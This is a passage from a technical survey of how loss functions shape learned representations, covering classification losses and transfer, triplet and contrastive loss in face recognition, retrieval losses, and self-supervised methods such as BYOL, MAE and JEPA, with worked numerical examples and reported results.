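The reason seems to be that the losses changed only the later layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared layers using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two networks match in their pattern of similarities between pictures. Networks trained with different losses were about as similar as two networks trained with the same loss until roughly the last third of the layers, where they diverged. In the last hidden layer, 92.8% of activations were non-zero with standard cross-entropy, compared with fewer than 25% with logit normalisation, cosine softmax or squared error. Fine-tuning changes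 these late layers a great deal, so it can undo much of the loss's effect on them.

This measure is most sensitive to the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss a difference confined to a few directions in which they vary little. But its results agree with the fine-tuning results and with Yosinski and colleagues' finding that early features are general and late ones are more specific to the task.

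### Class separation against transfer

The class separation column measures how tightly each class clusters in the last hidden layer:

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

Distance here is one minus the cosine of the angle between two representations. R² is 0 if the pictures in a class are as spread out as pictures in general, and 1 if each class has shrunk to a single direction. All eight alternative losses separated the classes more than standard cross-entropy did. Across the nine losses, more separation was associated with worse average transfer (a rank correlation of −0.93).

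The nine losses differ in many ways, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that separation is what matters. A second experiment is better evidence because Kornblith and colleagues changed only the temperature, the number by which cosine softmax divides each cosine before computing probabilities.

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|
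| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% |

At a temperature of 0.02, cosine softmax has almost the same separation as standard cross-entropy, the same ImageNet accuracy and nearly the same accuracy on Cars. Its poor results in the comparison of nine losses therefore come from using the temperature that worked best for ImageNet, not from its formula. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged but lowers accuracy on Cars by another 19 points.

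Two models of sports car can belong to the same ImageNet class. Training then shrinks the difference between their features relative to the differences between classes. Some of that difference may remain in the frozen features, but a linear classifier needs large weights to use such a small difference, and this experiment penalized large weights.

If this explanation is right, separation should help when the new task has the same classes as the old one, and it does. Label smoothing did better than standard cross-entropy (92.9% against 92.0%) on the Oxford pets dataset, where 25 of the 37 cat and dog breeds are also ImageNet classes. Networks with more separation also did better when Kornblith and colleagues discarded the ImageNet classifier and relearned it from 40,000 pictures. They describe such representations as overfitted to the training classes rather than the training pictures.

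More separation doesn't always mean higher accuracy on the original task either. Squared error produced the most separation but was not significantly more accurate than standard cross-entropy on ImageNet.

### Do all losses lead to the same features in the end?

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Are All Losses Created Equal*. They studied cross-entropy, label smoothing, squared error and focal loss. Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, so that easy examples count for less. With γ = 3, a picture with p = 0.9 counts a thousand times less than under plain cross-entropy. In the unconstrained features model, every global minimum of these four losses is a collapsed solution, so they all produce the same training features up to rotation and scale.

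Zhou and colleagues trained wide residual networks of four widths on CIFAR-10 for different lengths of time. Test accuracy depended on the loss when the networks were narrow or briefly trained. At the largest width, after 800 passes through the data, all four losses gave nearly the same accuracy. They suggest that when one loss appears better than another, training has stopped before reaching the global minimum.

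The ImageNet networks in the nine-loss experiment were far from full collapse, which would mean a class separation of 1. Standard cross-entropy reached 0.349. The two results can both be right, because one describes the end point of long enough training in a large enough network, and the other describes where training stops in practice. Zhou and colleagues also compared accuracy only on the original task and left transfer for future work. If all the losses did reach full collapse, their features would probably transfer equally badly.

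However, losses can differ in the path that training takes as well as its speed. Kornblith and colleagues found that with standard cross-entropy, class separation peaked early in training and then fell, while with the other losses it levelled off or kept rising. Perhaps it would have risen again with much longer training, but over the usual length the standard loss was moving away from collapse. The final results may not be exactly equal either. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) also trained for 800 passes, and label smoothing still gave lower test error and stronger collapse than cross-entropy. They point out that the label smoothing loss is lowest when all the wrong classes have equal probabilities, which directly favours the symmetric arrangement.

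Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, explain why losses with the same minimum can give different features after the same amount of training. They fix the length of every representation and weight vector at 1 and multiply the cosines between them by a scale factor, the inverse of the temperature. Both standard and sigmoid cross-entropy then have collapsed minima at every scale, but how quickly training approaches them varies greatly.

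Suppose there are ten classes, and a picture's cosine with its own class vector is 0.3 higher than with each of the others. At a scale of 8, the wrong classes together still receive a probability of 0.45, so training keeps moving the picture's features towards its class. At a scale of 64, a typical value in face recognition, they receive about 0.00000004, so training barely moves the features, even though they are still far from the class mean. Li and colleagues found that networks trained at a scale of 64 classified every training picture correctly, but the features within each class remained spread out.

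The temperature experiment on ImageNet fits this account well, since a temperature of 0.01, which is equivalent to a scale of 100, gave the least separation. Sigmoid cross-entropy also gave more separation there than standard cross-entropy. Li and colleagues attribute this kind of advantage to signals that stay strong after the correct class already has the highest score, as in the example with the 7.

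Li and colleagues describe features as better when they group each class tightly, whereas Kornblith and colleagues found that such features transfer worse. The two groups were considering different uses. A face recognition system should ignore everything that varies between photographs of the same person. But a new classifier that recognises car models using features trained on broader classes needs the variation within those classes.

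### Newer tests

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tested the trade-off on newer designs, including small vision transformers. They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and transferred the frozen features to eight other datasets. Cross-entropy features were 17.7 percentage points more accurate than squared-error features, consistent with the older ranking.

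They also found that, across the layers of a VGG network, more collapsed layers transferred worse but were better for detecting pictures unlike any in the training set. The better detection makes sense because an unfamiliar picture is easier to notice when every familiar class occupies a small region.

To get both benefits, Harun and colleagues divided the network in two. An extra loss term pushed neighbouring representations apart in the main part, and two layers with fixed weights after it encouraged collapse. In VGG-17, a classifier using the main part's output misclassified 41.9% of the transfer pictures, compared with 66.4% using the fixed layers' output and 49.5% for an ordinary VGG-17. The fixed layers were better for detection.

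The loss and the fixed layers may not account for most of the improvement in transfer. Harun and colleagues had also replaced batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations, with a different method. When they restored batch normalisation, the transfer error rose to 52.0%, which was worse than the ordinary network's. In the smallest transformer, all the changes together reduced the transfer error only from 52.7% to 52.6%.

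These networks and datasets are small by current standards, and there still seems to be no comparison of many losses on much larger ones. Kornblith and colleagues expected that larger datasets with more classes might reduce the trade-off. A training set with a separate class for each model of car would train the network to keep those models apart, so tight classes would do little harm on Cars.

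## What does triplet loss teach a network?

A classifier can only choose among the classes in its training set, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The people in them are usually not in the training set, and retraining the network for each new face is impractical. The task needs an embedding, a representation trained so that distances between inputs are meaningful. If photographs of one person are always close together and those of different people are far apart, a program can compare new faces by checking whether the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. It can also identify a face by finding the nearest known one, or sort a photo collection by person.

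Researchers had previously trained a classifier to name the people in the training set, then reused one of its hidden layers, hoping its features would also suit new faces. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) instead trained the embeddings directly with triplet loss, which depends only on the distances between them.

### One triplet

A triplet consists of three photographs. The anchor shows some person, the positive is another photograph of the same person, and the negative shows somebody else. If the network gives them the embeddings a, p and n, the loss is

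L = max(0, |a − p|² − |a − n|² + α)

The margin α is the minimum amount by which the negative's squared distance from the anchor must exceed the positive's. Suppose α is 0.2 and the squared distances are 0.5 for the positive and 0.6 for the negative. The negative is farther away, but only by half the margin, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. If the negative were at 0.7 or more, the loss would be zero and the triplet would have no effect on the weights.

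While the loss is positive we can ignore the max and expand the squares. The |a|² terms cancel, which leaves

L = |p|² − |n|² − 2a·p + 2a·n + α

and the gradients are

∂L/∂a = 2(n − p), ∂L/∂p = 2(p − a), ∂L/∂n = 2(a − n)

Gradient descent therefore moves the positive directly towards the anchor and the negative directly away from it. The anchor moves in the direction from the negative to the positive. The three gradients add up to zero, because shifting all three embeddings by the same amount changes no distance.

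The names of the people matter only for choosing the triplets, and the network has no weights that belong to a particular person.

Schroff and colleagues also scaled every embedding to length 1. The squared distance between two embeddings is then 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so it ranges from 0 to 4. Squared distances of 0.5 and 0.6 correspond to cosines of 0.75 and 0.7.

Labelling a pair of pictures as similar or different is difficult because the right label depends on the context. *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (Hoffer and Ailon, 2014) gives the example of two people, who are similar in a collection of random objects but different in a collection of people. Triplet loss avoids this difficulty by comparing distances, so each triplet only specifies which of two pictures is closer to a third.

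### Total collapse

Unlike cross-entropy, triplet loss is non-convex even as a function of the network's outputs, which here are the embeddings. Take one-dimensional embeddings with a and p both fixed at 0 and a margin of 0.2, so that

L = max(0, 0.2 − n²)

The loss is zero at n = 0.5 and n = −0.5 but 0.2 at their midpoint, n = 0, so it is not convex.

The midpoint in this example is a small case of total collapse, the failure in which a network maps every input to the same embedding. All distances are then zero, so every triplet has a loss of α. Each of the three gradients is a difference between two identical embeddings, so all three are zero, which makes the gradient zero for every weight in the network.

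Total collapse is a saddle point of the loss as a function of the embeddings, not a minimum. Moving the negative away by a small distance ε lowers the loss by ε², while moving the positive away raises it by ε². Schroff and colleagues found that training could still end in total collapse early on, depending on how they selected their triplets.

Most triplets soon have a loss of zero and teach the network nothing, so some selection is necessary. In a batch of 1,800 faces, 40 of them of the same person, a single anchor showing that person has 39 possible positives and 1,760 possible negatives, which makes 68,640 triplets. The obvious way to select them is to use the hardest negative for each anchor, meaning the closest photograph of anybody else.

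To see the danger, we can compare a triplet's loss with α, its value at total collapse. If we swap the distances in the earlier example, so that the positive is at 0.6 and the negative at 0.5, the loss is 0.3. Moving all three photographs to the same point would reduce it to 0.2. More generally, multiplying every distance by a factor c changes the loss of such a triplet to

c²(|a − p|² − |a − n|²) + α

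If the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, shrinking all the distances also shrinks the difference between them, which lowers the loss. Early in training, the hardest of many negatives is very often closer than the positive, so the loss on a batch of such triplets falls when the network pulls all the embeddings together.

Schroff and colleagues mostly avoided this by selecting semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but by less than the margin. The triplet with distances 0.5 and 0.6 is semi-hard. Semi-hard triplets have losses between 0 and α, so total collapse would increase the loss on all of them. This selection also reduces the influence of mislabelled and badly lit photographs, which tend to be among the hardest examples.

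Shrinking lowers the loss of a hard triplet, but so would separating the negative from the anchor. *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues, 2020) explains why gradient descent has trouble separating them. The gradient for the negative is 2(a − n), so the push weakens as the negative gets closer to the anchor. Using a smoother version of triplet loss, the paper also shows that when two embeddings on the sphere are close, most of the push points off the sphere, and rescaling the embeddings to length 1 removes that part.

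A further problem is that a weight change that moves the anchor towards a distant positive usually moves nearby embeddings in a similar way, including the negative. When Xuan and colleagues added this coupling to a simulation, the three embeddings in the hardest triplets drifted towards the same point. For triplets whose negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, they propose ignoring the positive and only pushing the negative away from the anchor. This let them train on the hardest negatives and improved retrieval on datasets whose classes are visually varied.

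Training on the hardest negatives doesn't always lead to collapse. Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem*, cite experiments by Hermans and colleagues in which these negatives clearly outperformed other choices. Hermans and colleagues used batches of 72 pictures, while Schroff and colleagues used batches of thousands, and both used embeddings with 128 dimensions. Xu and colleagues suggest that collapse becomes likely when the batch size is much larger than the number of dimensions.

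Batch size probably does matter, because the closest of a thousand negatives is more likely than the closest of fifty to be nearer to the anchor than the positive is. The role of the dimensions is less certain. The two sets of experiments differed in their data and in much else, and the theory of Xu and colleagues sets the margin to zero. With that margin, total collapse has a loss of zero, so it is a perfect solution instead of a bad one.

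*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) describes earlier findings that training with semi-hard negatives slows down as they become scarce, and that a mixture of easy, semi-hard and hard negatives can work better.

### FaceNet

FaceNet made triplet loss well known. Schroff and colleagues at Google trained it on between 100 and 200 million photographs of about 8 million people, using embeddings of 128 numbers and a margin of 0.2. Their best-known result came from a convolutional network with 22 layers and 140 million weights, trained from random initial values for 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of CPUs.

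The standard test at the time was Labeled Faces in the Wild, in which a system has to decide whether two photographs show the same person. FaceNet was right for 99.63% of the pairs. The previous record was 99.47%, from a system that combined 25 networks.

The more informative test used about a million photographs of people who did not appear in the training set. When the threshold was set so that the system wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people, it correctly accepted 87.9% of the pairs showing the same person. Embeddings with 64, 256 or 512 numbers did no better than those with 128, and the differences were not statistically significant.

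These results show that a network trained on comparisons can learn features that work for new faces despite changes in pose and lighting, but not that triplet loss is better at this than other losses, because Schroff and colleagues did not compare it with any. They also had far more data than their competitors, one of whose systems had learned from about 4,000 people. When Schroff and colleagues trained a smaller FaceNet on 2.6 million photographs instead of 26 million, the share of same-person pairs that it accepted fell from 85.1% to 76.3%.

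A low triplet loss also does not guarantee that one threshold will work for everybody. Suppose that photographs of Ann are at a squared distance of 1.0 from each other and at least 1.2 from anyone else's. Photographs of Ben are 0.2 from each other, as are photographs of Carl, and Ben's are 0.4 from Carl's. Every triplet satisfies a margin of 0.2, but any threshold that accepts Ann's pairs also accepts photographs of Ben and Carl as the same person. In practice, a single threshold worked well for FaceNet. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the best value was 1.242 for nine of the ten parts of the test and 1.256 for the other.

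### Does each person end up at one point?

Contrastive loss, which is older than FaceNet, uses labelled pairs instead of triplets. If D is the squared distance between two embeddings, a common version is

L = D for two pictures of the same class

L = max(0, α − D) for two pictures of different classes

The first line is zero only if D is zero, so the loss is lowest when all the pictures of a class are at one point, as in neural collapse, and different classes are at least α apart. Some versions stop pulling a pair together once the two pictures are within a set distance of each other, which allows some variation within a class, but many implementations set that distance to zero.

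Triplet loss has many other solutions. A person's frontal photographs and profiles could form two clusters at a squared distance of 0.5, and the loss would still be zero if everyone else's photographs were at a squared distance of at least 0.7 from both. Schroff and colleagues said they preferred triplet loss because it allows this freedom.

Levi, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses* that the freedom disappears if the labels are noisy. In a simple case, there are two classes and each label is independently correct with a probability of 90%. Take an anchor and two other pictures, one that truly belongs to the anchor's class and one that truly belongs to the other class. Let g be the squared distance from the anchor to the other-class picture minus the squared distance from the anchor to the same-class picture.

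The noisy labels assign the two pictures their proper roles as positive and negative with a probability of 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. With a probability of 9% they reverse the roles, and otherwise the three pictures don't form a triplet. The expected loss is

0.73 · max(0, α − g) + 0.09 · max(0, α + g)

With clean labels, any gap of at least α gives a loss of zero, but with noisy labels the second term keeps rising as the gap widens, so the expected loss is lowest when the gap g is exactly α. The gap can be exactly α for every picture in the anchor's class only if they are all equally far from the anchor. Putting each class at a single point makes those distances equal, and Levi and colleagues proved that every embedding with the lowest expected loss collapses each class to a point.

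This solution keeps different classes apart, so it is not total collapse, although Xu and colleagues call it that. The theorem also averages over random labels, whereas a mislabelled photograph in a real dataset keeps the same wrong label throughout training. Levi and colleagues argue that the noise can also represent the limits of what a network can fit. Even so, the theorem describes the best possible embedding, which training may not reach.

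Their experiments suggest that training does go in this direction. They trained a small network with triplet loss on handwritten digits from 0 to 5, labelled only as odd or even. They first picked each positive at random from the pictures with the anchor's label, and digits with the same label ended up in overlapping clusters. They then picked the picture with that label that was already closest to the anchor. A 3 then only had to be near some other odd digit, which could be another 3, and the digits formed separate clusters. The share of pictures whose nearest neighbour showed the same digit rose from 42.0% to 65.8%. For the digits 6 to 9, which the network had never seen, it rose from 35.2% to 42.3%.

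The benefit depended on how much structure the classes contained. Levi and colleagues trained on Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 alphabets, using only the alphabets as labels. Choosing the closest positive raised the share of nearest neighbours showing the same letter from 49.4% to 68.4%. The corresponding gain was 2.2 percentage points when the classes were car models and 0.3 when they were bird species. This agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that features with tighter classes transfer worse.

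Triplet loss does seem to leave somewhat more variation within each class than contrastive loss, at least on simple data. In *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, Zeng (2025) measured the spread within each class of handwritten digits after training with either loss. It averaged 0.0059 with triplet loss and 0.0030 with contrastive loss. But the average distance between classes was 1.48 with triplet loss and 1.03 with contrastive loss, so relative to that distance, both losses had reduced each class almost to a point.

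### Adding a margin to classification

Most face recognition research after FaceNet returned to classification, but with a margin. These methods start from cosine softmax, with each person in the training set as a class. A person's score is s·cos θ, where s is the scale and θ is the angle between the embedding and that person's weight vector. After training, engineers discard the weight vectors and compare embeddings with each other, so the system can handle people who weren't in the training set.

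ArcFace, the best-known loss of this type, adds a margin m to the angle for the correct person, y. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

L = −ln [ exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / (exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s·cos θ_k)) ]

where the sum covers everybody else. CosFace subtracts the margin from the cosine instead, and SphereFace multiplies the angle by it.

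Suppose there are only two people, and a photograph's embedding is 60° from the correct vector and 70° from the other one. At a scale of 64, ordinary cross-entropy gives the wrong person a probability of about 0.00004, so the photograph has almost no further influence on training. Adding a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°, increases the first angle to 89° when the loss is calculated. The wrong person now has the higher score, and the loss rises from almost zero to about 20. Training continues until the embedding is closer to the correct vector by more than the margin. The margin counteracts the fading training signal that Li and colleagues found at large scales.

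The disadvantage is the number of weight vectors. For the 8 million people in FaceNet's training data, these vectors would have added about a billion weights, seven times as many as its largest network contained. Triplet loss doesn't need these vectors, and it can also use data that contain only comparisons and no classes.

### What happened when researchers compared the losses fairly

By 2020, researchers had proposed many replacements for contrastive and triplet loss, and many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of contrastive loss. Musgrave and colleagues questioned these gains. They found that new methods often used better networks or larger embeddings than the older methods they were compared with, and that most papers tuned their settings on the test set.

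The results for the old losses had also been unfairly low. Some of them seemed to come from a 2016 implementation that used only a third as many triplets as there were pictures in a batch. With 32 pictures, four from each of eight classes, it used 10 of the 2,688 possible triplets. The implementation also used a margin of 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1.

Musgrave and colleagues then tested 13 losses under equal conditions. For each loss, they started from the same network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on half of the classes in a dataset, and tested it on the other half. They tuned each loss separately without using the test classes and averaged ten runs. The table shows, for some of the losses, how often a test picture's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

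| Loss | Birds | Cars | Products sold online |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the ImageNet network as it was) | 50.5% | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| contrastive (2006) | 59.7% | 69.8% | 69.3% |
| triplet (2006) | 55.8% | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| cosine softmax without a margin (2017) | 58.8% | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| CosFace (2018) | 59.6% | 74.7% | 70.7% |
| ArcFace (2019) | 60.2% | 72.1% | 70.9% |

The best loss beat contrastive loss by 0.4 percentage points on birds, 4.9 on cars and 2.3 on products. Musgrave and colleagues concluded that newer losses were only marginally better than contrastive and triplet loss, and sometimes no better. That is fair for birds and products, but the gain on cars is large enough to be useful. Triplet loss did worse than contrastive loss on all three datasets, so the extra freedom in its solutions brought no visible benefit.

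*Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven losses, including contrastive loss, triplet loss and ArcFace. Of the other four, N-pair and InfoNCE train the network to pick the matching picture out of many candidates. Supervised contrastive loss does the same but counts every picture of the anchor's class as a match, and center contrastive loss pulls pictures towards a learned centre for their class. The table again shows how often the nearest neighbour had the right class.

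| Loss | CIFAR-10 | Cars | Birds | Tiny ImageNet | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contrastive | 92.5% | 31.6% | **51.4%** | 70.3% | 88.5% |
| triplet | 92.2% | 31.7% | 46.4% | 73.0% | **89.0%** |
| N-pair | 91.3% | 10.9% | 21.9% | 43.7% | 84.9% |
| InfoNCE | 92.3% | 23.6% | 46.1% | **74.2%** | 87.5% |
| ArcFace | 77.8% | 13.0% | 29.7% | 43.1% | 69.5% |
| supervised contrastive | **92.7%** | **42.9%** | 44.1% | 64.9% | 88.1% |
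| center contrastive | 83.4% | 12.0% | 31.5% | 68.5% | 71.3% |

No loss did best everywhere, and the paper's text doesn't always match its tables. The text says contrastive loss did best on CIFAR-10, which is true only if a match anywhere among the ten nearest pictures counts. It also recommends triplet and supervised contrastive loss for fine distinctions, on the grounds that they preserve more variation within classes. Yet contrastive loss did best on birds, where the distinctions are fine, and it left slightly more variation than triplet loss on both birds and cars.

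ArcFace's poor results probably reflect a problem with the set-up, since it did well in the tuned comparison. On CIFAR-10 it came close to total collapse, with the ten classes almost on top of each other. Zeng and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the loss and their way of measuring distance. ArcFace's spread figures on birds are also identical to those for contrastive loss on CIFAR-10, which looks like a copying error.

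Small changes in the set-up can determine whether triplet loss or contrastive loss performs better. In Zeng's 2025 experiments, triplet loss scored 34.2% on birds, compared with 31.5% for contrastive loss. In 2026, with a smaller embedding, larger batches and longer training, contrastive loss scored five points higher than triplet loss.

The 2026 comparison provides little evidence about how a loss shapes a hierarchy of features, because Zeng and colleagues froze a vision transformer and trained only two small layers on top of it. All seven losses were applied to the same hidden features, so the results show how well each loss arranges existing features in an embedding. The test pictures also came from the same classes as the training pictures, so the experiment doesn't measure how well an embedding works for new classes. Musgrave and colleagues trained the whole network and tested it on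 new classes, but they started from ImageNet features and didn't examine the hidden layers.

### Faces and text in 2026

Face recognition now mostly uses cross-entropy with a margin, according to *FunFace* (2026). *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) describes SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace as standard practice. A fixed margin is the same for a blurred photograph as for a sharp one, so newer versions adapt the margin to the difficulty or quality of the picture, or increase it during training. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) calls ArcFace the standard open baseline and describes the Labeled Faces in the Wild benchmark as too easy to tell current systems apart.

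Systems have used face embeddings in much the same way since FaceNet. They compare two faces by the distance or cosine between their embeddings and search for the nearest match. Schroff and colleagues had considered it too indirect to train a classifier and take the embedding from a hidden layer, but this approach worked well for people outside the training set once the loss included a margin.

Text retrieval stayed closer to the triplet. A search engine has to find the documents that answer a query, and since most documents match only a few queries, there are no natural classes. The query takes the place of the anchor, a relevant document is the positive and other documents are the negatives. The usual loss is InfoNCE, which is cross-entropy over the candidate documents. If there is only one negative, it becomes

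L = ln(1 + exp((s_n − s_p)/τ))

where s_p and s_n are the query's similarities to the two documents and τ is a temperature. This is a smooth version of triplet loss, which never reaches exactly zero.

Current systems use many more negatives. In *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026), the model compares each query with one relevant document, 15 hard negatives, and the documents for the other 31 queries in the batch, for a total of 512 candidates. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's model for text, pictures, sound and video, which uses the same kind of loss. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) starts with negatives from the same batch and later switches to groups of eight selected candidates.

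Negatives still have to be chosen carefully, though for a somewhat different reason than in FaceNet. A document very similar to the query may answer it, even though nobody has marked it as relevant. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which searches images of document pages, therefore accepts a hard negative only if its similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's. If the positive has a similarity of 0.80, the limit is 0.76. Like semi-hard selection, this rule excludes negatives closer to the anchor than the positive is.

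*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) adds several other terms to this loss for a smaller Google model. The model is trained partly to copy the embeddings from Gemini Embedding 2. Small penalties on the similarities of matching and non-matching pairs make the scores easier to use with a single threshold, which comparisons alone do not ensure. Another term is the average squared dot product between the embeddings of different queries, with a matching term for documents. It would equal 1 if all the embeddings collapsed to the same point, but it is only about 0.001 when they are spread evenly over all 768 dimensions.

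## What do networks learn from losses that need no labels?

Classification and triplet losses both need someone to say which inputs belong together. Self-supervised losses take their targets from the data instead, so networks can train on billions of photographs or trillions of words that nobody has labelled. The network may have to match two altered copies of a picture, fill in a missing part, or predict the next word. Its features then depend on which properties of the input help with that task and which ones it can ignore without raising the loss.

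### Agreement between two views

Take a batch of photographs and alter each one twice at random, by cropping, blurring or recolouring it. The network turns each altered copy, or view, into an embedding of length 1. For a view with embedding z, the positive z⁺ comes from the other view of the same photograph, and the negatives come from other photographs. As in text retrieval, InfoNCE is the cross-entropy for picking the positive out of all these candidates:

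L = −ln [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / Σ_j exp(z·z_j/τ) ] = −z·z⁺/τ + ln Σ_j exp(z·z_j/τ)

The sum covers the positive and all the negatives, and τ is a temperature. The first term on the right pulls the two views together, and the second pushes z away from the candidates. If p_j is the probability assigned to candidate j, a step of gradient descent moves z in the direction

Σ_{j≠+} p_j (z⁺ − z_j) / τ

This is the formula for cross-entropy with class labels, with the other view in place of the correct class's weight vector. InfoNCE in effect makes every photograph its own class. Suppose τ is 0.1 and z has a similarity of 0.8 with the positive, 0.7 with one negative and 0.1 with another. The probabilities are then 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0007, so nearly all of the push comes from the negative more similar to z.

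Pushing the embeddings of different inputs apart also prevents total collapse, in which every input gets the same embedding. All candidates would then be equally likely, and with 512 of them the loss would be ln 512, or about 6.2.

The alterations determine what the network learns to ignore. A batch might contain a red tomato, a green tomato, a red car and a green car. If the views differ only in how they are cropped, an embedding that records both shape and colour can identify the right candidate every time, and the loss can approach zero. If each view is also recoloured at random, one view's colour no longer predicts the other's, so the best embedding records only shape. That embedding doesn't distinguish the two tomatoes, which leaves a loss of ln 2, and using colour would make the predictions worse. It is therefore of little use to a later classifier that has to separate ripe tomatoes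 from unripe ones.

Whoever chooses the alterations therefore supplies knowledge that would otherwise come from labels. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed linear models whose inputs contain useful and irrelevant directions. It proved that a model trained with labels learns to ignore the irrelevant directions given enough examples, whatever the alterations are, but that a model trained without labels may not learn this even from infinitely many examples if the alterations don't vary those directions.

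### Agreement without negatives

If we drop the term that pushes z away from negatives and minimise only |z − z⁺|², the network can reach zero loss by mapping every input to the same vector, which is called total collapse. Several successful methods nevertheless use no negatives.

Some label-free losses prevent collapse, where every input gets the same embedding, by controlling the statistics of the embeddings directly. In the linear models of Van Assel and colleagues, the coordinates of the embedding must each have an average square of 1 and be uncorrelated with one another, which a constant embedding can't satisfy. *LeJEPA* (2025) goes further and pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. According to *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026), each training step projects the batch onto randomly chosen lines and compares the resulting numbers with a standard Gaussian. This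 comparison detects both full collapse, which leaves zero spread on every line, and partial collapse, such as a batch squeezed onto a plane, which leaves zero spread on lines perpendicular to the plane.

*LeJEPA* proves that this distribution gives the lowest worst-case risk on later tasks. This supports using it when the task isn't known in advance, but another distribution may be better for the tasks people care about. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) disputes in its title both that the features have equal spread in every direction and that they should.

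Other methods, such as BYOL and DINO, use two copies of the network. The student learns by gradient descent to match the output of the teacher, whose weights follow the student's slowly:

θ_teacher ← m·θ_teacher + (1 − m)·θ_student

With m = 0.99, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student at each step. The gradient doesn't pass through the teacher, so a step can't lower the loss by making the teacher's output easier to match. The student often also has a small extra network, the predictor, which the teacher lacks.

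Total collapse is still possible. If both copies produced the same constant, the loss would be zero and training would stop. Korchinski and colleagues offer a reason why this doesn't usually happen in data2vec, a method in which the student receives a partly masked input and the teacher receives the whole input. At the start, the teacher's output contains information about the masked part, so the best prediction varies with the input and a constant does worse. As the student learns new features, the slower teacher acquires them too, which gives the student something new to predict. The argument depends on the teacher lagging behind, and collapse could still occur late in training, once there is nothing new left to learn.

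### Filling in missing pixels

Reconstruction needs no protection against total collapse because its target is the picture itself. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of a photograph's patches, typically 75%, and trains a network to predict their pixels from the rest, usually with squared error. But this loss weights every predicted pixel equally, whether it is part of a dog's ear or the lawn behind it.

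Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that training a network to reconstruct its input makes it learn the wrong things first. A linear network that compresses and reconstructs its input keeps the directions in which the pixels vary most, as principal component analysis does. If one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, leaving out the second raises the error by only 1, even if it contains everything that separates dogs from wolves.

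One study tested where the useful information in images lies by filtering a set of small photographs in 200 classes before training a classifier on them. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with only the directions of most variance, which accounted for 90% of the total, and 55% with only the directions of least variance, which accounted for 20%. Deep autoencoders trained in the same study learned the high-variance directions first and the others exponentially more slowly. This would help to explain why the features of masked autoencoders are still improving after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, long after the reconstructions look good.

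The mismatch depends on the pictures. It was small for images without backgrounds and grew with cluttered scenes, higher resolution and more classes.

Balestriero and LeCun trained two autoencoders with the same architecture on pictures from ten ImageNet classes. One learned only to reconstruct the pictures, while the other also had a classification loss. The two had the same reconstruction error on both training and test pictures, yet for a given error, classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. The reconstruction loss therefore leaves much about the features undetermined.

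The features a network learns also depend on how the input is damaged. For linear networks, Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding Gaussian noise doesn't help, because it leaves the choice of features unchanged. With noise of variance σ² in every direction, the network ranks a direction of variance λ by λ/√(λ + σ²), which still increases with λ, so the ranking stays the same. Masking changes the ranking because filling a hole depends on relations between parts of the picture. It improved the match between the learned features and classification on most harder datasets, though the best patch size varied. On some simple datasets, most forms of masking made the match worse.

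The filtering experiment shows where class information lies in the pixels, but it doesn't show what a large masked autoencoder has learned by the end of training, since a network with enough capacity can eventually represent both kinds of direction.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Another option is to hide part of the input and predict its representation. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder processes the visible part, and a predictor estimates the representation that a teacher network computes for the hidden part. The teacher can leave unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass, out of the target. I-JEPA applies this method to images and V-JEPA to video. According to *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026), most of these systems rely on a slowly updated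 teacher and a predictor to avoid collapse.

Van Assel and colleagues used linear models, in which the representations of two views must agree, to work out when comparing representations should beat reconstructing pixels. In a simple case, useful directions have variance S, irrelevant directions have variance N, and the alterations add fresh noise of variance α²N only to the irrelevant directions. The network can represent only as many directions as there are useful ones.

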